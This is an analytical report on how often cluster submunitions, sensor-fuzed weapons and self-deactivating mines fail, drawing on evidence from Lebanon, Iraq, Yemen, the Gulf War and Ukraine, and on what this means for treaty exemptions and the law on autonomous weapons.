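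Damage from spin mostly prevents arming, so it does not readily explain the armed duds, in which both the impact fuze and self-destruction had failed. If self-destruction still worked 74 per cent of the time, the impact fuze must have failed in about a fifth of the armed submunitions, compared with one in 270 in Norway. Such a high failure rate would be surprising on stony ground. Deteriorating detonators could explain the armed duds more easily, because a bad detonator stops both mechanisms from working. Only a trial of shells from the same 1990 stock could distinguish between these causes.

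### Objections from the maker and governments

IMI defended the M85 with a different measure, the "hazardous dud rate", which covered only armed duds. In a 2007 letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, it put this rate at 0.06 per cent and compared it with UN figures of 20 to 40 per cent for American submunitions, though those figures appear to cover all duds. The equivalent for the M85 in Lebanon would be about 5 per cent, some 80 times what IMI claimed. The cement-mixer tests also undermine the idea that unarmed duds are not hazardous.

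Israeli defence officials blamed the duds in Lebanon on the country's reliance on old American ammunition. According to Ynetnews' *IDF to halt use of US cluster bombs*, they said that the overall failure rate was below 15 per cent, less than the UN had estimated, and that Israel was switching to the M85. King and colleagues agree that the M85 failed significantly less often than the American types, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from self-destruction. The near-identical Israeli submunition without self-destruction would have made an ideal comparison. However, the study gives no failure rates for the 11 sites where researchers confirmed its use.

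Switzerland argued that technical changes made its M85s different from those used in Lebanon. King and colleagues reply that minor design changes would not prevent most of the failures they found. Borrie reports that when experts pressed a Swiss representative at a 2007 meeting, he eventually said Switzerland was confident because it had assembled the munitions at home.

The study's sponsors had interests too. Norwegian People's Aid was campaigning for a ban, and Norway, which paid for the research, was leading the talks to negotiate it. But Norway also stood to lose a large stock of M85s, and Dullum's institute had run the trials that made them look reliable. Dullum went to Lebanon sceptical of the high failure rates and argued with the head of the UN clearance centre before seeing the duds himself.

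In the treaty talks, the findings helped discredit the idea that self-destruction was a sufficient safeguard. Britain gave up the M85 in May 2008. Cooke (2008) confirmed for the Foreign Office, in *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*, that the Convention prohibited it.

Makers have continued to promise very low failure rates. B92, a Serbian broadcaster, reports a claimed rate of 0.01 per cent for the Ra'am Eitan, a newer Israeli cluster munition. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take almost 30,000 independent trials without a dud. Norwegian People's Aid re-released the M85 study after Lithuania cited better safety mechanisms when leaving the Convention. In its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), the charity argues that no newer cluster munition changes the study's main conclusions.

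### What carries over to sensor-fuzed munitions

King and colleagues excluded sensor-fuzed munitions from their analysis. The 10 per cent figure does not apply to these weapons, because they depend less on ground conditions and, unlike the M85, have electronic fuzes that lose power when a battery runs down. Half the duds in Lebanon were armed, and self-deactivation is meant to make such duds less dangerous.

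With sensor-fuzed munitions, it is still dangerous to rely on trials of newer stock in good conditions, or to treat a second mechanism as independent when it needs the first to work. There is also less public evidence about these munitions. Governments misjudged the M85 despite trials involving thousands of submunitions, while the published qualification test for BONUS covered 25.

The small number of submunitions per shell offers some protection against this uncertainty. The eight shells that opened normally at the three Lebanese sites left an average of just over five duds each. A BONUS shell carries two submunitions, so even if both failed, it would leave fewer than half as many duds, though each would be over 20 times as heavy. Norwegian People's Aid rejects claims that any submunition can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat, but it still lists sensor-fuzed weapons among the acceptable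 alternatives to cluster munitions.

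## Sensor-fuzed weapons in use: Iraq, Yemen, Syria and Ukraine

American forces first used sensor-fuzed weapons in combat in Iraq in 2003. Most reports since then have come from soldiers who fired the weapons or researchers who examined the remains. These reports rarely include both a count of duds and an estimate of how many submunitions landed, which searchers produced for the M85 at three sites in southern Lebanon. They are therefore better evidence of how sensor-fuzed weapons fail than of how often they fail.

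Most of the documented failures involve the CBU-105, which the Convention bans. They are still relevant to the exemption because the CBU-105's Skeets have the electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features that an exempt weapon must have.

### Iraq, 2003

The US 3rd Infantry Division fired 108 SADARM shells during its advance to Baghdad and recorded 48 destroyed vehicles. Two of its senior artillery officers, Thomas Torrance and Noel Nicolle, reported these figures in Field Artillery (2003), a US Army journal. Crews fired two to four shells at one or more stationary vehicles. Commanders liked the results enough to ask for SADARM instead of massed artillery.

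SADARM meets all five of the Convention's criteria, so this is combat evidence about an exempt weapon. The shells carried 216 submunitions, or 4.5 for each recorded kill. The other 168 may have missed, hit vehicles that were already burning, self-destructed or become duds, but the officers don't give a breakdown. At least one was a dud, and Jenzen-Jones reproduces a photograph of it.

Torrance and Nicolle complain that duds from older submunitions "littered the battlefield", but they do not mention any from SADARM. This omission is weak evidence that SADARM was reliable, because even a failure rate of one in ten would have left only about 22 duds along an advance of more than 700 km.

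The officers also report that SADARM's "danger close" range, within which a strike puts friendly troops at particular risk, was two kilometres, compared with 600 metres for the ordinary artillery shells it replaced. The range was longer even though each submunition could fire at only one object. This drawback also matters for anyone living near a target. Wind further restricted SADARM's use.

In northern Iraq that April, American and Kurdish forces advancing on Kirkuk met Iraqi vehicles, guns and troops along a four-kilometre ridge. John Knight, an American sergeant who directed air strikes from the ground, called in 16 CBU-105s, which carried 640 Skeets. In a promotional video by the manufacturer, Textron, he said the weapons destroyed more in five minutes than 16 ordinary bombs could have.

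Knight also said that troops felt comfortable using the CBU-105 where friendly forces would follow because it had "a zero dud rate". Textron itself claimed less. Its website gave a reliability of more than 99.6 per cent, as quoted by Common Dreams (2016), a progressive news site. At exactly 99.6 per cent, 640 Skeets would leave two or three duds on average, with about an 8 per cent chance of leaving none.

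In a 2008 paper, Rae McGrath, who had opposed the number and weight criteria during the treaty talks, described several kinds of CBU-105 failure in Iraq. The World's *Yemenis are terrorized by a weapon made in America* quotes his warning that it was "not a safe assumption" that every dud had deactivated itself, because so many other parts of the weapon seemed to have failed. Evidence from Yemen later contradicted the claim of a zero dud rate more clearly.

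### Six attacks in Yemen

A Saudi-led coalition began bombing Houthi forces in Yemen in March 2015. Researchers documented six attacks with CBU-105s over the next eleven months. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) calls this the first documented use by a country that had bought the weapon. Human Rights Watch attributes the attacks to the coalition, the only party with aircraft that could drop the bombs. Its researchers interviewed residents, visited some of the sites and studied photographs and video. Amnesty International investigated the attack at Harf Sofian.

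| Place and date | Civilians nearby | Reported injuries | Unexploded Skeets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Shaaf, Saada, 17 April 2015 | Several dozen buildings within 600 m | None known | None reported |
| Al-Amar, Saada, 27 April 2015 | Village about 100 m away, on market day | Two or three people, at least two of them civilians according to medical staff | Some still in canisters, one in residents' hands |
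| Sanhan, Sanaa, 21 May 2015 | Village of about 460 people, some of whom had left | Ten guards | At least 20, according to a guard |
| Harf Sofian, Amran, 29 June 2015 | Not given | Not given | None reported |
| Al-Hayma, Hodaida, 12 December 2015 | Fishing village 1.5 km from the port | A woman and two children | None reported |
| Cement factory quarry, Amran, 15 February 2016 | Village of about 300 families less than 1 km from the factory | None | Eight in canisters, one loose |

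Nobody outside the coalition knows how many bombs it dropped in each attack, from what height, or what it was aiming at. It is also unclear how thoroughly anyone searched most of the sites for duds.

### Canisters that did not release their Skeets

The best evidence of a failed weapon comes from the quarry at Amran, where factory workers photographed three canisters on a path (Human Rights Watch, 2016). One still held all four Skeets, and the other two held two each. Markings on the bomb casing gave a manufacturing date of July 2012, so the weapon was less than four years old and long storage cannot explain the failure.

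Photographs from Sanhan and al-Amar also show canisters with all four Skeets attached. These Skeets never searched for a target and could not self-destruct in the air. But the safeguard that keeps Skeets unarmed when their canister crashes intact may have worked. Jenzen-Jones learned of this safeguard from a confidential source.

This reassurance is strongest for canisters that kept all their Skeets. A canister that had released two and kept two must have completed more of the sequence. The remaining two may still have been unarmed, but no one can confirm that from a photograph.

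### Skeets that did not destroy themselves

A loose, intact Skeet is evidence of a different failure. If it left its canister and armed, it should have fired at a target or destroyed itself within eight seconds. One lay on the ground at Amran, and residents of al-Amar had taken another back to their village. While Human Rights Watch was investigating an attack on a remote village, a boy of about ten ran out and tried to hand its researchers an unexploded Skeet.

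Textron's chief executive argued that such remnants showed the weapon working "exactly as designed and with no threat to civilians". In his account, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2016), a munition had found no target in the air and had then disarmed itself on the ground. This cannot describe a Skeet that never left its canister. It is also a generous description of a loose Skeet, because deactivation is only the last resort. The Skeet may well have been inert by the time the boy picked it up, but only because its battery had run down after self-destruction failed, or because it had never armed.

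One account from al-Amar raises the more serious possibility that the Skeets' time limits failed. Ayid Muhammad Haydar, a resident, told Human Rights Watch (2015) that he heard about 15 small explosions over the two hours after the parachutes appeared, and about 20 more the next day. A Skeet's battery should run down within minutes, so if Skeets caused these explosions, both self-destruction and self-deactivation had failed many times. But Haydar did not describe seeing what exploded, and coalition aircraft carried out dozens of other strikes in the area on the first day. His testimony is a reason to investigate the time limits, but it is too uncertain to show that they failed.

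### Bombs dropped near civilians

Some of the harm came from where the weapon was used. At al-Hayma, the coalition was attacking a military port partly occupied by Houthi forces, but fishermen and petrol smugglers also used it. Witnesses saw two groups of about 20 parachutes open above the port. The wind carried some of them towards the fishing village.

One munition hit the wall of a house and sent metal fragments through the window, wounding Aziza Ahmad Ahdab and her four-year-old daughter. Doctors had to amputate Ahdab's lower right leg. Another munition wounded a 15-year-old boy who was lying on the floor of his home.

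The CBU-105's tail kit corrects for wind only until the bomb opens. After that, each canister drifts on its parachute, and its Skeets search wherever the canister carries them. The attack exposed a weakness in this design, because the search area moves with the submunitions and can extend beyond the edge of a port. If the witnesses were right that munitions struck walls before exploding, those munitions also failed to self-destruct at the intended height of about 15 metres.

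At al-Amar, the bombs fell on the weekly market day, when hundreds of people had come from surrounding villages. Residents said the nearest military site was two to three kilometres away. Researchers found six small craters in the asphalt of the main road, consistent with the effects of Skeets. The craters do not show whether the Skeets fired at vehicles or self-destructed while pointing downwards.

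Saudi Arabia admitted only one use of the weapon, in Hajjah governorate in April 2015, and said it had attacked vehicles. Human Rights Watch found no damaged or destroyed armoured vehicles at any of the sites it documented. Someone could have removed a wreck before the researchers arrived, but the absence of any wrecks makes it harder to believe that the coalition used the bombs mainly against armour.

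An unconfirmed report from Hajjah also described an attack on a military truck with a family inside. Residents had heard about it from others, and a local news outlet reported a similar incident. If the report is true, a Skeet could have killed or injured civilians even if it found a vehicle that matched its target profile, fired accurately and left no dud. None of the exemption's five criteria would prevent such casualties.

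### How dangerous are the duds?

Disposal experts who had handled Skeets considered them far safer than older duds, and the injuries in Yemen are consistent with that view. In Human Rights Watch's accounts, everyone wounded by CBU-105s was hurt during the attacks, not while handling duds afterwards. In Baqim, also in Saada governorate, villagers picked up submunitions of an older type the day after an attack. One exploded and injured four people, including a ten-year-old boy.

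These cases are too few to establish the risk. Human Rights Watch could not visit every site, and its researchers might never have heard about an injury that happened months later. Jeremy Binnie of the defence publisher IHS Jane's told The World that the triggering mechanism in the photographed Skeets should stop working after a time, but that people still had to be cautious around them. Under Pentagon policy, a submunition that has deactivated itself still counts as unexploded ordnance.

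Residents lack this expertise and cannot test a battery. Haydar picked up two canisters at al-Amar, one of which still contained a submunition, and hid them under rocks to keep them away from children. He had no clearance team to call, so hiding them was sensible, but it required him to handle the weapon.

Older weapons in the same area make the problem worse. A Human Rights Watch briefing note covering the period up to January 2016 lists 17 cluster munition attacks. Five involved CBU-105s and seven involved M26 rockets, each of which holds 644 submunitions without sensors. The Congressional Research Service reports that experts believe using older types alongside smart ones cancels out the smart ones' advantage. This is largely true for local people, who have to treat every unfamiliar object as the most dangerous kind, but less true for a disposal team that can identify a Skeet.

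### Why photographs do not give a failure rate

At Amran, people photographed nine unexploded Skeets, but nobody has established how many bombs fell. The failure rate was 22.5 per cent if there was one bomb and 4.5 per cent if there were five. It was below 1 per cent only if there were at least 23.

The eight Skeets still in their canisters probably would not count towards the American limit, which covers only armed duds. If one bomb released the other 32 and the loose Skeet had armed, the dud rate would be about 3 per cent. But even if the weapon's true rate were exactly 1 per cent, a batch of 32 Skeets would include at least one dud about 27 per cent of the time, so a single dud would not prove a breach.

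The account from Sanhan suggests a larger failure. A guard said he saw at least 20 unexploded Skeets, and a photographer later found at least 11 canisters, which means at least two bombs. If there were only two, a quarter of their 80 Skeets had failed to explode. The coalition would have had to drop 50 bombs in that one attack for 20 Skeets to be 1 per cent of the total, but the guard also described a series of about 12 explosions, which suggests far fewer bombs. However, the 20 Skeets could have come from five failed canisters, in which case perhaps none had armed.

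Finding a few duds at most attack sites would not prove that the failure rate was high, either. Haydar saw about 40 parachutes at al-Amar, which is consistent with four bombs carrying 160 Skeets. If each Skeet had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one dud would be 80 per cent.

Relying on photographs and residents' reports also biases the evidence towards failures. An intact canister is easy to recognise and photograph, whereas a Skeet that explodes leaves only fragments and perhaps a small crater. Residents are also more likely to report duds than their absence. But some duds may lie unseen in bushes or soft ground, so photographs can also underestimate the number of failures at a site.

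The details published with a photograph can be wrong. Human Rights Watch (2015) first linked pictures from al-Amar to a strike on 17 April, then changed the date to 27 April after visiting the village and studying more video. The number of Skeets in one canister is also uncertain. The Open Source Munitions Portal, a public archive of weapon images, describes a photographed canister from the attack as having two Skeets attached, while the text of Human Rights Watch's report mentions a canister with one. These may be different canisters, or the same one before and after somebody removed a Skeet.

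A survey like the one in Lebanon could resolve some of these problems. Searchers would need the coalition's release records or a reliable count of bomb casings. They would also have to search the whole area where the Skeets could have landed and check whether each dud had armed.

### The conditions of sale and the American response

The United States relied on a written promise from Saudi Arabia, required by US export rules, to keep the CBU-105 away from civilians. This was an instruction to the user rather than an engineered limit, since nothing in the bomb could detect a village or stop a pilot from releasing it there.

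The promise covered the 1,300 CBU-105s that the Pentagon contracted Textron to supply to Saudi Arabia in August 2013, enough to release 52,000 Skeets. Each bomb cost about $360,000 at the time. When evidence of attacks near civilians emerged, a Textron spokesman placed responsibility on the user, saying that if someone had dropped the weapon too close to civilians, "that is not supposed to happen". This fairly described the sale terms, but it also showed how little protection they offered once the bombs had left American control.

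On 27 May 2016, 13 months after the first documented attack, *Foreign Policy* reported that the White House had stopped transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch (2016) independently confirmed the report. The contract had required Textron to deliver the last CBU-105 by December 2015, and officials refused to say whether it had done so. The halt may therefore have prevented few or no deliveries under that contract, and it did not disable the bombs Saudi Arabia already had.

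In June, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against a proposal to bar funding for such transfers. Two months later, Textron told investors that it would stop making the weapon. Textron's *Form 8-K* (2016), a filing with the American financial regulator, cites reduced orders and the difficulty of getting government approval for foreign sales in the "current political environment". It does not mention technical failures.

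Public pressure over Yemen probably contributed to that environment, so the field reports, even without a failure rate, helped end production of a weapon that had passed the American reliability standard. The United States kept its existing stock, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force is gradually replacing its older area weapons with bombs that scatter fragments from a single warhead and contain no explosive submunitions. These bombs cannot leave dozens of small duds, but they also have no sensors to prevent them from detonating when there is no target below.

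### Syria and the reuse of duds

In October 2015, photographs from Syria showed a Russian SPBE submunition that had landed without functioning. The SPBE is about five times as heavy as a Skeet, and its warhead can penetrate about 70 mm of armour from 100 metres. The photographs do not show how many submunitions had fallen or whether the dud had armed.

Jenzen-Jones cites a video in which Jabhat al-Nusra, then al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, gave guidance on reusing failed submunitions, including SPBEs. The video is evidence that the group wanted to reuse these duds, but it does not show how often anyone succeeded or whether any of the resulting weapons caused casualties.

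Self-deactivation does not prevent such reuse, because it leaves the warhead intact. Jenzen-Jones considers reuse a particular concern because improvised bombs with cruder warheads of the same general type had already seriously threatened soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen.

Self-destruction, when it works, leaves no warhead for armed groups to take. But the Convention sets no success rate for it, so a weapon whose self-destruct mechanism often failed could still meet the criteria and supply armed groups with warheads, even if every battery ran down on time.

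### Ukraine and the exempt shells

When Jenzen-Jones published his study in October 2021, no army had fired SMArt 155 or BONUS in combat. Ukrainian forces have used both since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The war therefore tests weapons that members of the Convention, including France, Germany and Sweden, chose to keep. The weapons' performance in Ukraine cannot be inferred from the CBU-105's failures in Yemen or from the small BONUS qualification test.

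Germany began fielding SMArt around 2000, and its makers had scheduled a new production run to start in 2024. Any shells Ukraine fired before then came from earlier runs, and some may have been older than the 16-year-old M85s in Lebanon. Their age is worth recording because their performance could show how well the sensors, batteries and self-destruct mechanisms withstand storage.

Combat video is a poor measure of that performance. Soldiers have more reason to publish a hit than a shell that found nothing, so video tends to overstate success, while photographs of duds tend to overstate failure. Video of a hit also does not show what happened to the shell's other submunition. Even a complete record of destroyed vehicles would leave the dud rate unknown, as it did for SADARM in Iraq.

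Ukraine's artillery units can record how many shells they fire and where they aim them, which outside researchers in Yemen could not do. Clearance teams could later compare those records with what they find on the ground. If they thoroughly searched the areas where 150 shells had released their 300 submunitions and found no duds, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 per cent, provided the failures were independent. The teams would also need to record whether each dud had armed and whether its battery had run down, because a count alone would not show which safeguard had failed.

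## Mines built to switch themselves off

A mine is a simple machine that triggers itself. States have set time limits on mines since 1907, and American forces used about 118,000 mines with both self-destruction and self-deactivation features in the 1991 Gulf War. No sensor-fuzed munition has been used in combat on that scale.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

The states that met at The Hague in 1907 wanted to protect merchant shipping from mines that explode when a ship's hull touches them, but judged a ban impossible. Hague Convention VIII instead requires the mines to become harmless on their own. A drifting mine must do so within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose. Torpedoes must also become harmless once they have missed their target.

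The one-hour countdown starts when human control ends, so a built-in limit replaces supervision. An anchored mine must become harmless if it leaves the spot where its user put it. Sensor-fuzed munitions have no such limit, as the attack on the port at al-Hayma showed.

The 1907 treaty set no failure rate and provided for no tests. States that lacked suitable mines only had to convert theirs "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every state fighting in the war had joined. According to the legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since. It also covers only contact mines, so it excludes modern influence mines, which detect a ship without touching it. Finland and Benin feared the same kind of obsolescence when they objected to fixed technical criteria in Dublin. According to the study, the treaty nonetheless influenced customary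 law, which binds states through their settled practice.

### Ten per cent and one in a thousand

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), which revised a protocol to the 1980 weapons convention, introduced numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation mechanism, and with the two mechanisms combined, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

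In a field of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may still be intact on day 31. All 1,000 may still be live, because the back-up has until day 120 to work. After that, at most 10 may function. If self-destruction only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable 990 of the remaining 1,000 mines, or 99 per cent. A clearance team would still have to deal with the 990 disabled mines.

The second limit applies to both mechanisms together, so a common-cause failure counts against it. That makes it better than separate limits for each device, but proving compliance would be slow. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit, testers would have to leave 2,995 activated mines for 120 days and find none still working. The limit also covers only activated mines, so it excludes those that never arm, as the American rule for cluster munitions does.

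The 2008 exemption for sensor-fuzed munitions uses the same two mechanisms, and the Convention's definition of self-deactivation closely follows the Protocol's. But the exemption has no equivalent of the Protocol's deadlines, maximum failure rates or duty to clear the weapons after hostilities end.

The Protocol also has large gaps. Troops can lay by hand anti-personnel mines that have no time limit if they fence, mark and guard the area, and clear it before they leave. This replaces an engineered limit with supervision. If an enemy attack drives the guards away and makes compliance impossible, the state no longer has to maintain the fence or clear the mines. Supervision can therefore end in the middle of a battle, leaving mines that may work for decades.

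States could also wait up to nine years before applying the time limits to mines they already had. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the Protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and sets no failure rate or number of days. When states later discussed stricter rules for these mines, "active life" was one of the two most controversial issues, according to a negotiating paper from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

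### What 118,000 mines left in the Gulf

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) reports, from the services' records, that American forces used 117,634 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War. Nearly all were Gators, a mix of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines that aircraft drop in bombs. The mines had self-destruct timers of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If a mine failed to self-destruct, its battery was supposed to run down within 120 days.

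The Pentagon claimed that self-destruction worked 99.99 per cent of the time. At that rate, the whole war should have left about 12 intact mines. Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), an American contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of Kuwait, reported finding 1,977.

In its reply to GAO, the Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable. CMS had reported 746 duds of one artillery-fired type, the Remote Anti-Armor Mine (RAAM), but American forces had recorded firing only 432. Either the count or the firing records were wrong, and nobody has explained the discrepancy. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the disputed figures.

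| Assumption | Intact mines | Mines used | Share left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's claimed rate | 12 | 117,634 | 0.01% |
| All the mines CMS reported | 1,977 | 117,634 | 1.7% |
| RAAM left out | 1,231 | 117,202 | 1.1% |
| Gators only | 1,046 | 116,770 | 0.9% |
| Gators only, if the US had dropped its entire 1990 stock | 1,046 | About 700,000 | 0.15% |

Even the last row, which uses the largest total the firing records allow, gives a rate 15 times the Pentagon's. If the firing records are right, the Pentagon's rate could be correct only if CMS misidentified about 99 per cent of the mines it counted as Gators. The firm had no obvious reason to inflate its count, since Kuwait paid it by the area cleared, not the number of items found. The Pentagon's manager for mine programmes visited the operation and thought its records thorough and accurate. The true rate may be even higher, because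 the count covers only one sector and American aircraft also dropped Gators in Iraq.

The Army's field manual gave a higher failure rate than the Pentagon did: 2 to 5 per cent of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. At that rate, between about 2,350 and 5,900 of the mines used in the Gulf would have been left intact, which fits the contractor's count far better than 12 does.

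Different counting rules may explain much of the gap. In Gator tests, 3 per cent of the anti-tank mines and 5 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing did not arm. In the Gulf, those rates would have left about 4,000 unarmed mines on the ground. If the 99.99 per cent covers only armed mines, it could be correct but would not help anyone estimate how many mines a clearance team will find.

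The number of duds also does not show how many could still work as mines. The Pentagon based its claims on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines, which left none live. That is strong evidence for the test conditions, where the true rate of live mines was probably below one in 22,000. It is weaker evidence for self-deactivation, the back-up, which the Pentagon said worked more than 99.999 per cent of the time. If self-destruction fails once in 10,000 mines, a trial of 67,000 tests self-deactivation only about seven times, unless the testers disable self-destruction. Norway's M85 trial had the same problem.

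Some evidence suggests that not all the remaining mines were inert. CMS staff told GAO they had seen what they thought were Gators explode without any apparent trigger more than a year after the war. They suspected the desert heat was the cause. In one test, an anti-tank mine failed to explode when triggered, then activated after someone picked it up and shook it.

Other American mines also had problems in later tests. In a test of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, though GAO lists only one of them as a dud that could still explode. An Army study in 2000 put the dud rate for RAAM at more than 7 per cent with the short timer and more than 10 per cent with the long one.

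The time limits could not protect anyone who entered a minefield before the mines switched off. According to an Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without recording or reporting them, and ground units moved through minefields they did not know about. The services attributed no American casualties to American mines, a point the Pentagon stressed in its reply. But they could not identify the type of mine or other explosive in 142 cases, so the lack of confirmed casualties from American mines is only mildly reassuring.

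### Why the timer was enough for neither mines nor the M85

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). The treaty makes no exception for "smart" mines, so an anti-personnel mine that destroys itself after four hours is as illegal as one that lasts 40 years. Yet in 2008 many of the same governments accepted sensor-fuzed munitions with the same two safety mechanisms, self-destruction and self-deactivation.

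The Pentagon could cite tests of tens of thousands of mines, far more than the published test of BONUS covered, so better evidence of BONUS's reliability cannot explain the difference.

The type of victim explains more. An anti-personnel mine targets people, whether soldiers or civilians, and a timer does not change this. Sensor-fuzed munitions target vehicles, so they are less likely to respond to a civilian on foot, though not to a civilian lorry. The Mine Ban Treaty makes the same distinction, since it does not ban anti-vehicle mines, even those with no time limit. Its text suggests that the target class mattered more to its negotiators than duration did.

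A long active period still limits what a commander can know about who will set off a mine. A Gator on its longest setting stays active for 15 days, more than 300,000 times as long as a BONUS submunition searches. A gun crew with a recent report from the target area may know roughly who is on a road now, but nobody knows who will walk along it during the next two weeks. Even if every mechanism works, self-destruction on day 15 does not help someone who steps on the mine on day three.

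A complete ban is also easier to verify. If an inspector finds an anti-personnel mine in an army's operational stocks, the state has to explain why it is there. With an exemption for reliable self-destructing mines, the inspector would have to establish the mine's type, how long its timer ran and how often the mechanism failed. The Gulf War dispute shows how hard it is to establish a failure rate, even for a government auditor studying its own country's weapons. The 2008 criteria on number and weight avoid some of this difficulty.

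Fear of loopholes pushed in the same direction. Amended Protocol II defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, which lets a state argue that a mine has another primary purpose. The Mine Ban Treaty's definition leaves out "primarily", as does the one used by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group.

American policy soon showed what a loose definition allows. In 1998, President Clinton directed the Pentagon to end its use of anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003. The Pentagon told GAO that it took this to cover only "pure" anti-personnel mines, not those packed with anti-tank mines. On that reading, a small mine that was banned on its own was allowed when packed with anti-tank mines. Clinton had also ordered the Pentagon to develop a new mixed system, which gave it a reason for this reading, but an Army handbook acknowledged that the system would not comply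 with the Mine Ban Treaty.

The closest match in 2008 for a smart anti-personnel mine was the M85, not BONUS, and governments rejected both the mine and the M85. They accepted sensor-fuzed munitions such as BONUS because those weapons were also limited to a narrower class of targets, acted for a much shorter time and existed in few countries. The decisions on smart mines and sensor-fuzed munitions are therefore fairly consistent.

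### The case for non-persistent mines

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty and has argued for decades that a mine with a reliable time limit is a different kind of weapon. The military argument is that mines slow an attacker, steer his forces towards places where the defender can concentrate fire, and protect flanks with fewer troops. In mixed minefields, the anti-personnel mines discourage soldiers from walking in and disarming the anti-tank ones. Gulf War records offer little support, since none of the services reported that American mines had caused any enemy casualties or vehicle losses. But the records were poor, and a minefield can also work by diverting the enemy.

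The humanitarian argument is stronger than opponents sometimes allow. An army that lays 10,000 mines without timers leaves up to 10,000 working mines when it withdraws. If the mines only just meet the Protocol's limits, 10 still work after 120 days. Even by the Army manual's worst estimate, 95 per cent of the mines destroy themselves on time and most of the rest should lose power within months, so people returning to the area a year later would face far fewer working mines.

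American policy has nevertheless changed with each administration. In 2020, the White House cancelled President Obama's ban on using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, saying the ban could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". The Washington Times (2020) reported that defense officials claimed the chance of a mine staying active past its set period was 6 in 1 million. Showing this directly would take about 500,000 trials without a failure, more than seven times as many as the Pentagon had reported in 2002.

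President Biden restored most of the restrictions in June 2022. But in late 2024 his administration agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and a second batch followed twelve days after the first, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed Biden's policy on 2 December 2025. The interim rules from the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set no geographical limits and let regional commanders authorise the use of mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. American forces may still use only mines that have both self-destruction and self-deactivation features, and every activated mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days.

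The American rules go further than Amended Protocol II, which allows mines without timers inside guarded fences. They are also stricter in one respect than the Mine Ban Treaty, whose members may lay anti-vehicle mines that last indefinitely. The American rules require time limits for these too. A bus driver on a formerly mined road would be safer under the American rules, at least once the 30 days had passed.

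The policy's weakest point is its assumption about reliability. It states that mines which "reliably self-destruct and self-deactivate" appropriately reduce the humanitarian risk, but gives no failure rate of its own. It does require a programme to check the mechanisms in stored mines, which is sensible given what happened with the 16-year-old M85s in Lebanon. GAO reported that every American mine since 1970 had used the same design for self-destruction and self-deactivation, so a weakness in the design could affect many types at once.

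Hegseth's memo also encourages the services to look for systems that troops can switch on when a threat appears and off when it has passed. Army officials had asked for this after the Gulf War. Such a system would restore some supervision and shorten the time a mine is dangerous, as long as the radio link and the people operating it survived the battle. The mines would still need a timer as a back-up.

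### The European withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Poland left last, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift. The treaty had 166 members before the five left. All five cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the five exits the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

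Ukraine, which is still a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members rejected this at their meeting in December, saying the treaty does not permit suspension. The treaty also does not let a country withdraw while at war.

The departures show a downside of making no exception for smart mines. A government that wanted only mines with a 30-day limit had to leave the whole treaty to get them, and after leaving, it could also have the older kind. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines. Amended Protocol II still binds all three, but it allows them to lay mines without timers along a fenced and guarded border.

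An exemption might have kept some of these states in the treaty, though Lithuania's record suggests otherwise. Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, even though that convention's exemption would have let it keep or buy BONUS and SMArt, because it wanted weapons that the exemption did not cover.

Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) links the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, not to the countries that left the treaty. The total does not distinguish between mines with and without timers, so it cannot show how many people the American approach would have spared.

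## Whether technical limits satisfy the law on autonomous weapons

The user of an autonomous weapon has to obey international humanitarian law, the rules on how armed forces may fight, even if every sensor, timer and battery in the weapon works as designed. In a position paper published in October 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that nobody can use these weapons lawfully without strict limits on what they strike, where and for how long. It also argues that built-in limits do not make an attack lawful by themselves.

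### Judging every strike in advance

Anyone who launches an attack has three main duties. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target, reduce civilian harm and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

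These duties fall on people and require them to judge particular circumstances. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place, so the user's last certain chance to apply the law is just before activating it.

The ICRC concludes from this that users must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make. They have to consider anything that might trigger it anywhere in its area while it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes during that time. A weapon that can strike many kinds of object over a large area for hours creates too many possibilities for anyone to assess.

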